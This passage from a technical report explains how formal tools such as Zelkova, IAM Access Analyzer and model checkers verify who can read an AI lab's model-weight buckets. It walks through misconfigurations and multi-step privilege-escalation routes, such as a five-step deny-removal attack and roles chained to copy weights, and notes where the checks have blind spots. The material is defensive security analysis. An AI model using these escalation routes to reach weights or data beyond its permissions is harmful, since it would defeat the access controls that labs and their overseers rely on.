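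Stedi's checker left out conditions and resource-based policies, so it could not have found the mistake in the lab's bucket policy. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, half the checks took less than 58 milliseconds and 90% took less than 265, but the slowest took more than 12 seconds. Jeon and colleagues also saw cases that took a minute or more, and wildcards greatly affected how long checks took. These times are not directly comparable with Amazon's, which came from real policies and several solvers.

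In *CloudSec*, Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues (2023) built an open-source checker that can also handle other providers' policies. They tried it on Tapis, a platform that thousands of researchers use to share data and run computations. Tapis could already check whether a given user could access a given file, but it could not check all the permissions at once. For one project, they generated more than 3,000 policies from the platform's permissions and proved that only users with the admin-scientist role could read or write files in a protected directory.

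Stubbs and colleagues needed both the Z3 and cvc5 solvers, because each found some proofs that the other could not. In one small test, cvc5 proved that every path beginning with `/sys1` also begins with `/`, but Z3 never finished. In another test, involving five short statements, Z3 found the proof and cvc5 never finished. A lab that builds its own checker would be wise to run more than one solver.

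### Whether simpler checks would be enough

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, a UCLA student researcher who had rebuilt Zelkova argued that automated reasoning and formal guarantees were "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The researcher still encouraged companies to adopt tools like Zelkova, but advised them to be careful about how much value they expected.

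Some of AWS's own examples support the objection. To show what Zelkova can do, AWS described a bucket policy whose author wanted to block one principal but wrote a statement allowing everyone except that principal, which opened the bucket to the rest of the world. Zelkova catches this mistake, but so does a simple search for allow statements that name an exception instead of a principal. AWS now warns about that pattern and about `ForAllValues` on a field with a single value.

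The second warning would have caught the `ForAllValues` version of the lab's mistake. It also flags doubtful wording in policies written by experts. *AWS Access Analyzer*, a public log of AWS's checks on 837 of its own ready-made policies, lists the warning for one of them, `TagGovernancePolicy`. The wording may not be a security hole, since the warning is only that it "can be overly permissive".

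Pattern searches work less well for the `IfExists` version. A search that flagged every `IfExists` would also flag the pair of conditions in AWS's documentation, along with deny statements in which the suffix is harmless. A solver can distinguish these cases, but for the pair, the engineer has to add the fact that every request has either an internet address or a network field. Otherwise, the solver will raise a false alarm about a request with neither. With that fact in the formula, the solver accepts the pair when the boundary permits both sources, and still rejects the network condition on its own.

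A pattern search can also miss a pair of address ranges that together cover the entire internet, such as `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`. But a short program that adds up the ranges would catch this mistake, so finding it does not require an SMT solver.

Mistakes that depend on several statements are harder to anticipate. Suppose the lab allows contractors to read `lab-weights/*` but denies them `lab-weights/model-?/*` to keep them away from the models. This works for models 1 to 9, but when the lab uploads `model-10`, contractors can read it, because the question mark matches exactly one character. Neither statement looks suspicious, and tests on the first nine models would pass. A solver could find the problem before model 10 existed, because it checks every possible file name and not just those in the bucket.

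The objection is therefore reasonable for simple policies. A lab could require every policy on its weights to follow one of a few approved templates, and a program would only need to check that each policy matched its template. Proof is more useful where engineers write policies freely, because a pattern search finds only the mistakes someone thought to list. The solver also returns most answers in a fraction of a second.

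The same talk also objected that a proof is only as strong as the rule it checks, and that Zelkova's comparisons make broad rules difficult to write. This criticism is harder to answer. "No contractor may read any model's weights" is a clear instruction to a person, but a boundary policy has to identify the contractors' roles and where the weights are stored. If a researcher copies the weights to a bucket called `lab-scratch`, a rule about `lab-weights` will not cover the copy, and the proof will still succeed.

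## Defining public access so that a machine can test for it

An engineer needed some skill to decide which requests were acceptable, express that decision as the lab's boundary policy and interpret the solver's answer. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues describe these three steps as the obstacle to wider use of Zelkova in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*. Most AWS customers will never write a boundary policy, but they still need to know whether strangers can read their files.

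AWS could check one rule for all its customers, that a bucket is not public. A solver can't prove this without a definition of "public", and the obvious definitions don't work. If a policy is public whenever it names everyone as a principal, a policy that names everyone but admits them only from one private network counts as public. If a policy is public only when it allows every possible request, an owner could make an open bucket "private" by blocking a single IP address. A limit on the number of readers would also fail, because a large company may want to share a file with all its staff.

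According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, AWS wanted a definition that matched what customers mean by "public" and was precise enough to use in proofs. It also had to work without extra information from customers, so that they could turn on the protection with one click.

### Inferring whom the owner trusts

AWS chose to work out from the policy itself whom the owner trusts, then check whether the policy lets in anyone else. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* explains that only some parts of a policy can establish trust. An account number can, because somebody owns and controls the account. Nobody controls who uses a first name, so it can't establish trust by itself, and an owner who admitted every user called Andrew would be admitting strangers. Admitting every Andrew in one account is fine, because the account limits who that includes.

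In 2020, Malik Bouchet and colleagues at AWS turned this idea into a formal property called Trust Safety. A policy has the property if it allows access only to trusted principals. To check it, they compile the policy into a formula that describes untrusted access. If no request can make the formula true, the policy is safe. In outline, the test for a policy X is:

```
public(X) = there is a request r such that
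            (X allows r)
            and not (r comes from a trusted entity named in X)
```

The test covers every action, so a policy that lets strangers upload files but not read them is also public.

According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 treats a policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values of certain fields, such as the principal, the requester's organisation, the private network or the range of internet addresses. A fixed value contains no wildcards or policy variables, which are placeholders that AWS fills in for each request. For example, `vpc-lab` would qualify because it identifies one network, but `vpc-*` would not because it matches any AWS customer's private network.

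A policy can contain many restrictions and still be public. In one of AWS's examples, the requester must be a user named Alice with a finance department tag who belongs to some AWS organisation. She must also sign in with two-factor authentication, use an encrypted connection and send the request from the address 10.20.30.40 on a private network. A stranger could meet all these conditions because none of them depends on anything the bucket's owner controls. He could create a user called Alice in his own account, give her the tag, and set up an organisation and a private network.

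The reverse happens in another of AWS's examples, where one statement allows everyone to read the files and a second denies everyone outside a named organisation. The policy is not public, because only people in that organisation can read the files. It would still not be public if the organisation had hundreds of thousands of users.

Running a solver on every policy would be too slow for a service that handles millions of requests per second. Bouchet and colleagues therefore remove the trusted access first, which leaves a much smaller policy that covers only untrusted access. In the lab's bucket policy, the only allow statement names the role `serving`, so nothing would remain and the check could finish without a solver. Most policies don't need the solver either. By 2020, S3 was using the method to analyse millions of policies a day.

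### Counting internet addresses

The original method did not count trusted entities. A policy might name a dozen accounts, but there are a trillion possible account numbers, so any list that a person would write leaves out nearly everyone. Internet addresses are different because there are far fewer of them and a policy can name them in large blocks, as in the pair of ranges that a pattern search can miss:

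| Range | First address | Last address | Number of addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `0.0.0.0/1` | 0.0.0.0 | 127.255.255.255 | 2,147,483,648 |
| `128.0.0.0/1` | 128.0.0.0 | 255.255.255.255 | 2,147,483,648 |
| Both | 0.0.0.0 | 255.255.255.255 | 4,294,967,296 |

An S3 policy can admit the whole internet by naming two fixed address ranges, neither of which is `0.0.0.0/0`, the usual way to write "everywhere". If S3 accepted any fixed range as non-public, that policy would pass. But if S3 treated each address as a separate entity, it would raise false alarms about companies that own large blocks. A single company may own all of `19.0.0.0/8`, which contains 16,777,216 addresses.

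AWS treats a policy as public if it allows untrusted requests from more than 16,777,216 IPv4 addresses, or one 256th of the total. This is the size of a /8 range, which AWS chose as the threshold after talking to customers because it is the largest block that a single entity owns. Half of all IPv4 addresses is 128 times the limit. For IPv6, the newer and much larger address system, AWS treats any range broader than /32 as public.

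Checking the threshold takes more than adding up the ranges in a policy. Some ranges overlap, deny statements remove others, and a range doesn't matter if the same statement also requires a trusted account. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* works through a policy with four statements:

- Allow requests from `201.0.0.0/7` by anyone in account 444455556666.
- Allow requests from `14.0.0.0/7` by a user named Alice.
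- Allow requests from `20.0.0.0/7` by a user named Bob.
- Deny all requests from `14.0.0.0/8`.

The first statement drops out because it names an account. The names Alice and Bob establish no trust, so the addresses in the next two statements count. The method then divides the addresses into groups that the policy treats identically. If the policy allows a request from one address in a group, it allows the same request from all the others, so the solver has to test only one address per group:

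| Group | Addresses in the group | Does the policy allow any request? | Addresses counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `14.0.0.0/8` | 16,777,216 | No, the deny statement blocks Alice | 0 |
| `15.0.0.0/8` | 16,777,216 | Yes, from Alice | 16,777,216 |
| `20.0.0.0/7` | 33,554,432 | Yes, from Bob | 33,554,432 |

The total is 50,331,648, three times the threshold, so the policy is public.

The solver does all this in a single query, with a formula that adds up the sizes of the allowed groups. One of Zelkova's four solvers, NFA2SAT, can't do arithmetic, so the researchers also wrote a version of the query that avoids it. This version works out in advance the minimal combinations of groups that would exceed the threshold, which here are `14.0.0.0/8` together with `15.0.0.0/8`, or `20.0.0.0/7` alone. The solver then checks whether the policy allows every group in at least one combination. This policy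 does, because it allows `20.0.0.0/7`.

The researchers tested both versions on 700,000 randomly chosen policies that contained internet addresses, with a limit of three seconds per policy. After they removed the trusted statements, 225,215 policies still needed analysis. The arithmetic version ran out of time on 13 policies and the other on 7. Both averaged 8 milliseconds per policy and finished 90% of the policies within 21 milliseconds each.

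These policies were mostly simple, producing 1.1 groups on average and never more than nine. In the worst case, the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the formula. The results show that the method is fast on the policies customers write, but they are little evidence of how fast it would be on unusually complicated ones.

The threshold is a convention, and the check does not establish who owns an address range. A lab might mean to admit only its own offices but mistakenly enter a /8 range belonging to an internet provider. S3 would not classify the policy as public, even though it would admit anyone using that provider's addresses.

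### Refusing or overriding a public policy

Block Public Access uses these verdicts in two of its settings. `BlockPublicPolicy` rejects new public policies. `RestrictPublicBuckets` leaves existing public policies unchanged but limits access to AWS's own services and authorised users in the owner's account. Two other settings deal with access control lists, which AWS counts as public if they grant any permission to all users or to "authenticated users".

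The override applies to the whole bucket. Suppose a lab's evaluation bucket has an old policy with one statement that admits a testing firm's account and another that accidentally admits everyone. When the lab turns on `RestrictPublicBuckets`, S3 blocks the firm as well as the public, even though the firm's statement would be acceptable by itself. The firm regains access once the lab deletes the public statement.

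S3 also treats a policy as public if the solvers run out of time. That keeps the check sound, but it can lock outside readers out of a bucket whose policy nobody has changed, for example if a solver update makes one query slower. When AWS tested cvc5 as a replacement for CVC4, cvc5 timed out on some queries that CVC4 could answer, so AWS kept both.

AWS recommends turning on the block for a whole account, because anyone allowed to change a bucket's policy could give themselves permission to turn off that bucket's own block. The block also has to stay on, because it doesn't edit existing policies or access control lists. A bucket that was public before becomes public again as soon as someone removes the block.

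### Producing a list of who has access

S3 can block public policies automatically because most customers don't need public buckets. It can't automatically block a policy that shares a bucket with one outside company, because a lab may want a testing firm to read its evaluation results, and only the lab knows which firm it has hired.

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, launched in December 2019, reports who has access in "findings" and leaves the decision to the owner. Gacek (2020), in *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, contrasts this with traditional verification, in which people write both the policy and the rule to check it against. With Access Analyzer, people still write the policy, but the program produces the findings and people only judge them. Gacek, who works on automated reasoning at AWS, calls this "pay-as-you-go specification".

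There are too many possible requests to list, so Backes and colleagues group them by the names that appear in the policy, using a method they call stratified abstraction. The program starts with a very broad group and moves to narrower ones only when it needs to, which Gacek compares to twenty questions.

Their example involves two private networks and two organisations. Adapted to a lab, it might be a policy for a bucket of evaluation results. The lab has a main network, `vpc-lab`, and a network that visitors also use, `vpc-guest`. Its own organisation is `o-lab`, and the testing firm's is `o-tester`. The policy has three statements:

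- Allow any request that comes through `vpc-lab` or `vpc-guest`.
- Allow any request from a member of `o-tester`.
- Deny any request that comes through `vpc-guest`, unless the requester belongs to `o-lab`.

One way to summarise the policy is to test every combination of network and organisation:

| Network | Member of `o-lab` | Member of `o-tester` | Anyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `vpc-lab` | allowed | allowed | allowed |
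| `vpc-guest` | allowed | denied | denied |
| Any other | denied | allowed | denied |

This takes nine checks and gives five findings, some of them redundant. The whole first row, for instance, amounts to "anyone on `vpc-lab`". Stratified abstraction gets a shorter list by checking, for each group, whether the policy allows some request that none of the narrower groups includes:

1. The broadest group is everyone. The only requests outside all the narrower groups come from people in neither organisation who are on neither network, and the policy denies them. "Everyone" is therefore too broad to be a finding, and the program divides it into four groups, one for each network and each organisation.
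2. The policy allows people from neither organisation to use `vpc-lab`, so "anyone on `vpc-lab`" is a finding. It allows testers on other networks, so "anyone in `o-tester`" is a finding too. It denies people from neither organisation on `vpc-guest`, and it denies the lab's own staff on other networks, so the program divides these two groups further.
3. Only one of the resulting combinations is not already part of a finding, namely members of `o-lab` on `vpc-guest`. The policy allows them, which gives the third and last finding.

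The program needed six checks. The three findings are sound because every request the policy allows falls under at least one of them, so an owner who accepts all three can accept the whole policy. The findings might also reveal a mistake. If the lab had assumed that only its staff could use `vpc-lab`, the first finding would show that the policy never required this, so a contractor on that network could read the results.

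The second finding is slightly too broad, because the policy denies testers who are on `vpc-guest`. An exact finding would need an exception, and AWS decided that exceptions would make findings harder to understand. The error is safe for security, because an owner who accepts that testers can read the files from anywhere has no reason to object if they can't read them from one network.

To evaluate the method, Backes and colleagues took a random sample of 1,387 policies in use and excluded those with fewer than ten possible findings, which left 165 policies of 56 to 810 lines. The program took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all but one policy, which took 2,267 milliseconds per finding. It returned no more than half of the possible findings for 85% of the policies, and no more than a fifth for 64%. It ran 22% of the possible checks for the median policy, but had to run all of them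 for 15% of policies.

The lists are therefore quick to produce and usually much shorter than they could be. The study did not test whether reviewers notice mistakes in them, which matters more to a lab that relies on a reviewer to spot someone who should not have read access.

### The zone of trust

The customer chooses an account or organisation as the zone of trust, and Access Analyzer treats sharing inside it as intended. The external access findings cover only principals outside the zone, because reporting every employee who could open a file would produce far too many findings.

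The choice changes what the lab learns about the same bucket. Suppose `lab-weights` is in an account used only for model weights, and the lab's organisation also contains accounts for research, testing and office software. The table shows what Access Analyzer would report for different grants in the bucket's policy, assuming that Block Public Access is off:

| The policy allows | Is it public? | Finding if the zone is the account | Finding if the zone is the organisation |
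| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The role `serving` in the same account | no | no | no |
| A research account in the lab's organisation | no | yes | no |
| The testing firm's account | no | yes | yes |
| Everyone | yes | yes | yes |

If the zone of trust is the whole organisation, the lab gets no warning when someone shares the weights with the office software account. That might be acceptable for meeting notes, but for weights the better zone is the account that holds them, because few other accounts should have access and each extra finding is worth reading. The external findings still don't cover people inside the weights account. AWS has a separate kind of analyser for them, which also examines identity-based policies.

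The findings describe the access a policy permits, whether or not anyone has used it. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the tool doesn't look at access logs to produce them. The tool also ignores the state of outside accounts. If the lab grants access to a testing firm's account, Access Analyzer reports it even if no user in that account can currently read the files, because the firm could later add one who can.

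Sometimes the tool can't fully determine whether a statement lets in an outsider. AWS says this is rare, and that in such cases the tool reports a finding even though it may be false. This is a sensible choice for model weights, because a missed grant could let someone copy the model, while a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. But reviewers who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss findings without reading them.

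The reviewer can archive the finding if the access is intended. Otherwise, the reviewer has to edit the policy, and Access Analyzer marks the finding as resolved once the access is gone. A later change to the permissions or conditions produces a new finding. For example, if the lab had archived a finding that the testing firm could read evaluation results, and someone then allowed the firm to delete them, the lab would get a new finding.

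Access Analyzer examines a policy after somebody has attached it, so an outsider keeps the access until someone acts on the finding. Block Public Access can stop a public policy from ever taking effect, which is the main practical difference between the two tools. They can also disagree in rare cases. If a policy lets everyone perform an action that S3 doesn't support, Block Public Access treats the bucket as public in case S3 adds the action later, but Access Analyzer may not.

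### When the wrong reader is a single account

Suppose an engineer mistypes one digit of the testing firm's twelve-digit AWS account number in the policy for `lab-weights`, and the resulting number belongs to another AWS customer. That customer's administrator could then give a user permission to read the weights. S3 treats a fixed account number as trusted, so the policy would not count as public, and Block Public Access would accept it even with all four settings on.

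An attacker could do the same thing deliberately. Someone who had taken over an engineer's account and could edit the bucket's policy could add one outside account and use it to copy the model. They wouldn't need to make the bucket public, which S3 might refuse to allow.

Exposing customer records to one unauthorized account will probably harm a company less than exposing them to the whole internet. With model weights, most of the harm may come from the first unauthorized copy, so proving that a storage bucket isn't public rules out only the most careless kind of exposure.

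Access Analyzer would report the wrong account with either zone of trust, since that account is outside both. But the finding would identify the account by number, and AWS notes that the tool doesn't know who owns an outside account. A reviewer expecting a finding about the testing firm might archive this one without checking all twelve digits. The lab can avoid this by keeping a list of approved account numbers and having a program compare each finding with it. It could also put the approved accounts in a boundary policy, so that Zelkova rejects any policy that grants access to another outside account before that policy takes effect. Either way, the lab has to state whom it trusts, which AWS's definition of "public" doesn't require.

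## Working out who inside the organisation can read the weights

A lab's weights bucket can pass all the checks for outside access and still have readers nobody expects. Suppose the policy on `lab-weights` names only the role `serving`, S3 does not class the bucket as public, and Access Analyzer reports no outside access. A log-collection program in the same account might still be able to read the model, because somebody once gave its role permission to read every bucket, and that permission does not appear in the bucket's policy.

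The lab needs to know which of its own employees, programs and AI agents can read the weights. An AI agent that runs experiments sends its requests under a role, as any other program does, so the checker has to find the users and roles that can read the bucket holding the weights. To do this, it has to combine policies that are attached to different things and often belong to different accounts.

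### Why separate checks give wrong answers

Barnett and colleagues use three cases to show that a checker can't examine each policy separately and then combine the verdicts. In a lab version, a role called `researcher` in research account 111 requests to read a file in `lab-weights`, which belongs to account 222.

- **Case A:** The bucket's policy allows account 111, but the role has no policy of its own. AWS refuses the request, because the research account has not given the role permission.
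- **Case B:** The role's policy allows it to read the bucket, but the bucket has no policy. AWS refuses again, because the bucket's owner has not agreed.
- **Case C:** The role's policy allows it to read the bucket, and the bucket's policy allows account 111. AWS allows the request. The bucket's policy leaves the choice of readers to the research account, which has chosen this role.

The table shows what Zelkova would conclude from each policy on its own:

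| Case | Does the bucket's policy allow `researcher`? | Does the role's policy allow it? | AWS's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | no | no | refuse |
| B | no | yes | refuse |
| C | no | yes | allow |

Cases B and C have the same pair of verdicts but different outcomes, so no way of combining the verdicts can be right in both. The problem is the "no" in case C, which arises because the formula for the bucket's policy requires the principal to be `111`, while the principal in the request is `111/researcher`. A checker that required a "yes" from both policies would wrongly report that the researcher can't read the weights in case C. One that required only one "yes" would get case C right but raise a false alarm in case B.

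The rule that AWS applies in these cases is:

```
allowed = no policy explicitly denies the request
          and the role's policy allows the role
          and (the bucket's policy allows the role
               or the bucket's policy allows the role's account)
```

A deny statement in the bucket's policy counts whether it matches the role or the role's whole account.

In Case C, anyone who reviews the bucket's policy by eye sees one account number. To find out who can actually read the weights, they also have to check the identity-based policies in the research account.

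### Building one formula from several policies

Barnett and colleagues built IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, which can answer questions about sets of policies. They kept Zelkova for the individual policies and wrote a small language to describe how AWS's authorization engine combines them. They chose this over translating the engine's code directly into logic because that code has to make about a billion decisions a second, and formulas produced from it would be hard for both people and solvers to work with.

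The main operation in this language takes a policy, a request with some parts filled in, and an outcome such as "allow". It uses Zelkova to produce a formula for the requests that would get that outcome from that policy. In case C, the tool does this three times:

1. It evaluates the role's policy with `111/researcher` as the principal.
2. It evaluates the bucket's policy with `111/researcher` as the principal.
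3. It evaluates the bucket's policy again with `111` as the principal.

The third evaluation represents delegation, in which an account passes its own access on to its users and roles. It applies only if the requester is a kind of principal that can receive delegated access. The full model also covers longer chains of delegation, such as those for temporary sessions under a role.

Putting the three results together gives a formula like this:

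```
("111/researcher" = "111/researcher"
 and a = "getObject" and r begins with "lab-weights/")
and
(  ("111/researcher" = "111" and a = "getObject")
   or ("111" = "111" and a = "getObject")  )
```

The comparison `"111/researcher" = "111"` is false, but `"111" = "111"` is true. The formula therefore holds for any request to read a file in the bucket, so the solver finds the access that the separate checks missed.

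All three evaluations share the variables *a* and *r*, so they describe the same request. Without shared variables, the tool could raise false alarms. For example, if the role's policy allowed it to read only `model-7/*` and the bucket's policy allowed account 111 to read only `results/*`, each policy would allow some read, but no file would satisfy both, so the role couldn't read anything.

Barnett and colleagues describe three uses of the tool inside Amazon. A security team uses it to find every principal that can reach highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. Another team uses it to check proposed changes to Amazon's service control policies before they take effect, in case a change would grant access that should never be allowed or remove access that an application needs. A service that sets up resources in customers' accounts uses it to check in advance whether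 the customer's policies will block any of its actions.

The tool handles about two million requests a week. In a random sample of one million, the median response took 182 milliseconds and 99% took no more than 349. At the median speed, a lab with 5,000 users and roles and ten sensitive buckets could check each user and role against every bucket in about two and a half hours, even if it ran the checks one at a time.

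Amazon's security team had written its own code to merge identity-based policies and service control policies before sending them to Zelkova. The new tool's results matched that code's on all 3,819 of the team's requests, though it took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The team switched anyway, partly because Barnett and colleagues had tested the new model against the real engine. The switch also let the team include resource-based policies.

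### Internal access findings

In June 2025, AWS added internal access findings to Access Analyzer. AWS said security teams previously had to review policies by hand or rely on pattern matching. For each resource the customer selects, the analyser lists the users and roles in the account or organisation that can reach it. AWS says the analysis covers identity-based and resource-based policies, both kinds of organisation-wide limit, and permissions boundaries, which cap what a single user or role can do.

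The internal analyser covers six types of resource: two kinds of S3 bucket, two kinds of database snapshot, and the tables and streams of the DynamoDB database. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* shows that the external analyser covers many more, including disk snapshots, shared file systems, container images, encryption keys and roles. If the lab's serving machines load the weights from a shared file system, the internal findings for the bucket won't show who can read that copy.

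Several other limits affect how a lab would set it up:

- **Whole buckets only:** The lab can't select a single folder or file, as AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer* explains. If weights and meeting notes share a bucket, the lab can't monitor the weights separately, so it should give them their own bucket.
- **Size of the organisation:** The analyser can't produce internal findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles combined. A lab could exceed this with far fewer employees, because programs have roles too.
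- **Number of readers:** If more than 3,000 principals can reach one resource, the analyser returns an error and no list, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*. For a weights bucket, that error would be alarming enough by itself.
- **Timing:** After the first scan, the analyser rescans once every 24 hours. If someone grants access in the morning and removes it in the afternoon, the grant may never appear in a finding.

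AWS's *Document history for IAM* lists no changes to internal analysers between their launch and May 2026, although AWS extended them to its US government regions in July 2025 (AWS, 2025). The documentation still gave the 70,000 limit in August 2026.

The lab also has to choose a zone of trust for each analyser, and a poor combination leaves a gap. If it sets the external analyser to the whole organisation and the internal analyser to only the weights account, the external analyser would miss the role `researcher` because it is inside the organisation, and the internal analyser would miss it because it is outside the weights account. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* says that using the same zone for both gives complete coverage. For weights, the lab could also set the external analyser to the weights account and the internal analyser to the organisation. The external analyser would then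 report that the research account has been given access, and the internal analyser would name the roles in that account that can use it.

A finding names a user or role, which may not correspond to one person. If 400 researchers and their AI agents all work under `researcher`, the lab gets one finding for that role. To count the people and programs that can read the weights, the lab also has to know who can use each role named in the findings.

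### Reaching the weights in more than one step

Someone who can't read the weights now may be able to gain access. The simplest way is to take on a role that can read them. With the right permissions, they could also edit such a role's policies or run code on a machine that holds the role. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) describes a variation on the last method, in which a user who is allowed to start new machines and choose their roles can start one with more access than their own.

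Attackers have used indirect access to reach sensitive data. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, describe the 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker used one machine's role to assume a second role, which could read files in S3. A list of principals with direct access to those files would have omitted the first role.

A lab can have the same problem with only five principals:

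| Principal | What it can do | Can it read the weights now? | Steps needed to gain access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `serving` | Read the weights to answer users | yes | 0 |
| `training` | Read the weights to continue training | yes | 0 |
| `deploy` | Change the code on the serving machines | no | 1 |
| `access-admin` | Edit the trust policy of `training` | no | 1 |
| `coding-agent` | Take on the role `deploy` to release software | no | 2 |

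The `deploy` role could add code to a serving machine that copies the weights somewhere else. The `access-admin` role could add itself to the trust policy of `training` and then take on that role. The AI agent working as `coding-agent` could take on `deploy` and copy the weights the same way. Two principals have direct access, but all five have eventual access, meaning they can read the weights now or could gain the ability to.

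A program can find them by working backwards from the weights:

```
reach(0)   = principals that can read the weights now
reach(n+1) = reach(n), plus every principal that can
             take control of a principal in reach(n)
```

The first set contains `serving` and `training`. The next round adds `deploy` and `access-admin`, and the one after that adds `coding-agent`. Another round adds nobody, so the program stops.

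If the lab stops `coding-agent` from taking on `deploy`, the number of principals with eventual access falls to four. It could also exclude `deploy` by removing its permission to change the serving code, but then someone else would have to update the serving machines. Some principals will always need permissions like this, so the lab can't expect to reduce the list to those with direct access and has to decide which indirect routes to accept.

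Going by AWS's description, internal access findings would list only `serving` and `training`. The internal analyser combines the policies as they stand and doesn't consider what a principal could change. The lab also can't select `serving` as a resource to find out who inside the organisation can take it on, because internal analysers don't support roles. The external analyser does check roles' trust policies, so it would report an outsider who could take on `serving` directly. That check covers only outsiders, and only the single step of taking on a role.

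### Searching for longer routes

Working backwards is enough when each step only adds access, but an attacker can also remove obstacles along the way. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give an example in which only roles whose names begin with `dept1/` may read a classified bucket. The bucket's policy explicitly denies everyone else. A role called `dept2/Admin` can manage other roles whose names begin with `dept2/`, but can't change itself. An attacker who controls it can still read the files in five steps:

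1. Create a new role whose name begins with `dept2/`.
2. Give the new role permission to do anything in S3.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy, including its deny statement.
5. Read the files.

This matters for a lab that relies on a deny statement to keep requests from outside its private network away from the weights, because anyone with permission to delete the statement can remove that protection. A resource control policy that applied the same restriction would still be in force after step 4, unless the attacker could change that too.

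Shevrin and Margalit find such attacks using model checking, a method that searches through the states a system can reach. Each state records which credentials the attacker holds and whether each policy is original, updated or deleted. The model treats any policy the attacker edits as allowing whatever the attacker wants, so the solver doesn't have to work out the new wording. The checker tests whether the attacker can reach the target in one step, then in two, and so on. It found attacks of up to five steps in under a minute in accounts with hundreds of resources.

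The attacker may need to give up some access to gain more later. For example, attaching a policy to a role could add both an allow statement that the attacker needs and a deny statement that blocks something else. The model checker can handle this because it tracks the effect of each action in order.

The model leaves out network restrictions. It treats a condition on the requester's internet address as met in an allow statement and unmet in a deny statement, so the deny statement has no effect. The checker may therefore report attacks that the lab's network rules would stop. That is safer than missing real attacks, although a lab that depends heavily on network rules could get many false alarms. The checker can still miss an attack that depends on a technique nobody has added to the model. Shevrin and Margalit took many of their techniques from a security company's published list of known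 methods.

Hu and Khurshid tried to make the list of techniques more complete. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand and wrote 219 templates, each describing how one kind of entity can gain the permissions of another. They sorted the templates into five categories:

| How the attacker gains permissions | Example | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking AWS to grant them directly | Attaching a policy to oneself | 15 |
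| Getting another service to change them | Updating a deployment template so that a program gets a new role | 149 |
| Inheriting them | Joining a group that already has them | 6 |
| Running code as someone else | Replacing the code of a program that has them | 42 |
| Taking over credentials | Creating a new access key for another user | 7 |

More than two-thirds of the templates involve getting another service to change permissions. Hu and Khurshid report that Shevrin and Margalit's checker doesn't cover this category at all, and that none of the four earlier tools they examined fully covers any of the five categories.

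Hu and Khurshid's tool found every escalation that the earlier tools they tested missed. Most of the test cases were synthetic, though. An AI model wrote 500 of them using much of the same literature on known attacks that Hu and Khurshid used to define their categories, so a good score on those is not surprising. The two configurations from real companies are better evidence. Both contained routes of at least five steps, and the earlier tools failed on them.

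Amazon runs multi-step checks on its own services before it launches them. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues) describes Security Invariants, a tool that draws a graph of cloud resources and uses Zelkova to determine which of them can access which others. In the paper's example, a role can take on a second role and, through it, a third. The third role can attach policies to the first, so the first can make itself an administrator.

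Security Invariants can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. The teams that received its findings marked 7% as not useful, usually because another safeguard already dealt with the problem. Only 0.1% of findings were wrong. These figures cover all the tool's checks, including many on topics such as encryption and logging, and don't measure how many indirect routes the tool misses.

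To run such a search on a lab, an outside auditor would normally need its full access configuration, which the lab may not want to hand over. Hu and Khurshid built a second version of their tool for this situation. The lab chooses which users, roles and services to disclose, and the tool gives them anonymous labels. The tool then queries the lab about details such as whether a particular role has a particular permission, and the lab can decline to answer. Any route the tool reports is real, assuming the answers are true. If it finds none, the auditor learns much less, because the lab may have withheld the role or declined the question that would have revealed one.

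## Whether the checker's model matches the running cloud

Suppose a lab has given a checker its whole access configuration, and the checker has proved that only `serving` and `training` can read `lab-weights`. The proof is about formulas that the checker built from the lab's policies. S3 doesn't use those formulas when a request arrives. It uses AWS's authorization engine, which is a separate program. The proof therefore applies to the real bucket only if four things are true:

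- The checker has collected every policy and setting that affects the bucket.
- Its formulas mean the same as the policies.
- The solver's answer is correct.
- The authorization engine decides real requests by the rules that the formulas describe.

### Comparing the model with the engine

One way to test a model is to send the same requests to it and to the engine, then compare the answers. Barnett and colleagues did this for their model of how AWS combines several policies. They also wrote a third program that follows AWS's public documentation as closely as possible, to check whether the documentation was right.

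Random policies rarely apply to random requests, so most random tests would be meaningless. The team instead generated about 1,500 cases covering the possible combinations of policy types, in which a policy might allow the request, explicitly deny it or not mention it. The model and the engine gave the same result in every case.

The program based on the documentation missed two cases. One combined a permissions boundary with `NotPrincipal`, which makes a statement apply to everyone except the principals it names. AWS has since changed its documentation to warn customers not to use a `NotPrincipal` deny statement for users or roles that have a permissions boundary. A lab could easily write such a statement, because "deny everyone except `serving`" is an obvious way to restrict access to a bucket.

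Gaps like these matter most to people who build checkers outside Amazon, because the engine's code is closed and they have to rely on the documentation and their own test requests to AWS.

The 1,500 cases varied whether each policy allowed the request, but not how the policy was written. If Zelkova misinterpreted an unusual wildcard or date condition, all 1,500 cases could still pass. Barnett and colleagues trusted Zelkova's model of a single policy because Amazon had tested it heavily and used it for more than seven years, but they give no figures for that testing. The agreement holds only for the engine they tested, so Amazon has to repeat the comparison when the engine changes.

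### Proving the engine correct

Amazon has also verified the engine itself. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years building a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The team wrote a simple specification of what the engine should do and a fast program to do it, then proved that the two always give the same result.

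Wildcard matching shows how this works. In outline, the specification is:

```
match(pattern, text) =
  true,  if both are empty
  false, if only the pattern is empty
  if only the text is empty:
      the pattern starts with * and match(rest of pattern, text)
  if the pattern starts with *:
      match(rest of pattern, text) or match(pattern, rest of text)
  otherwise:
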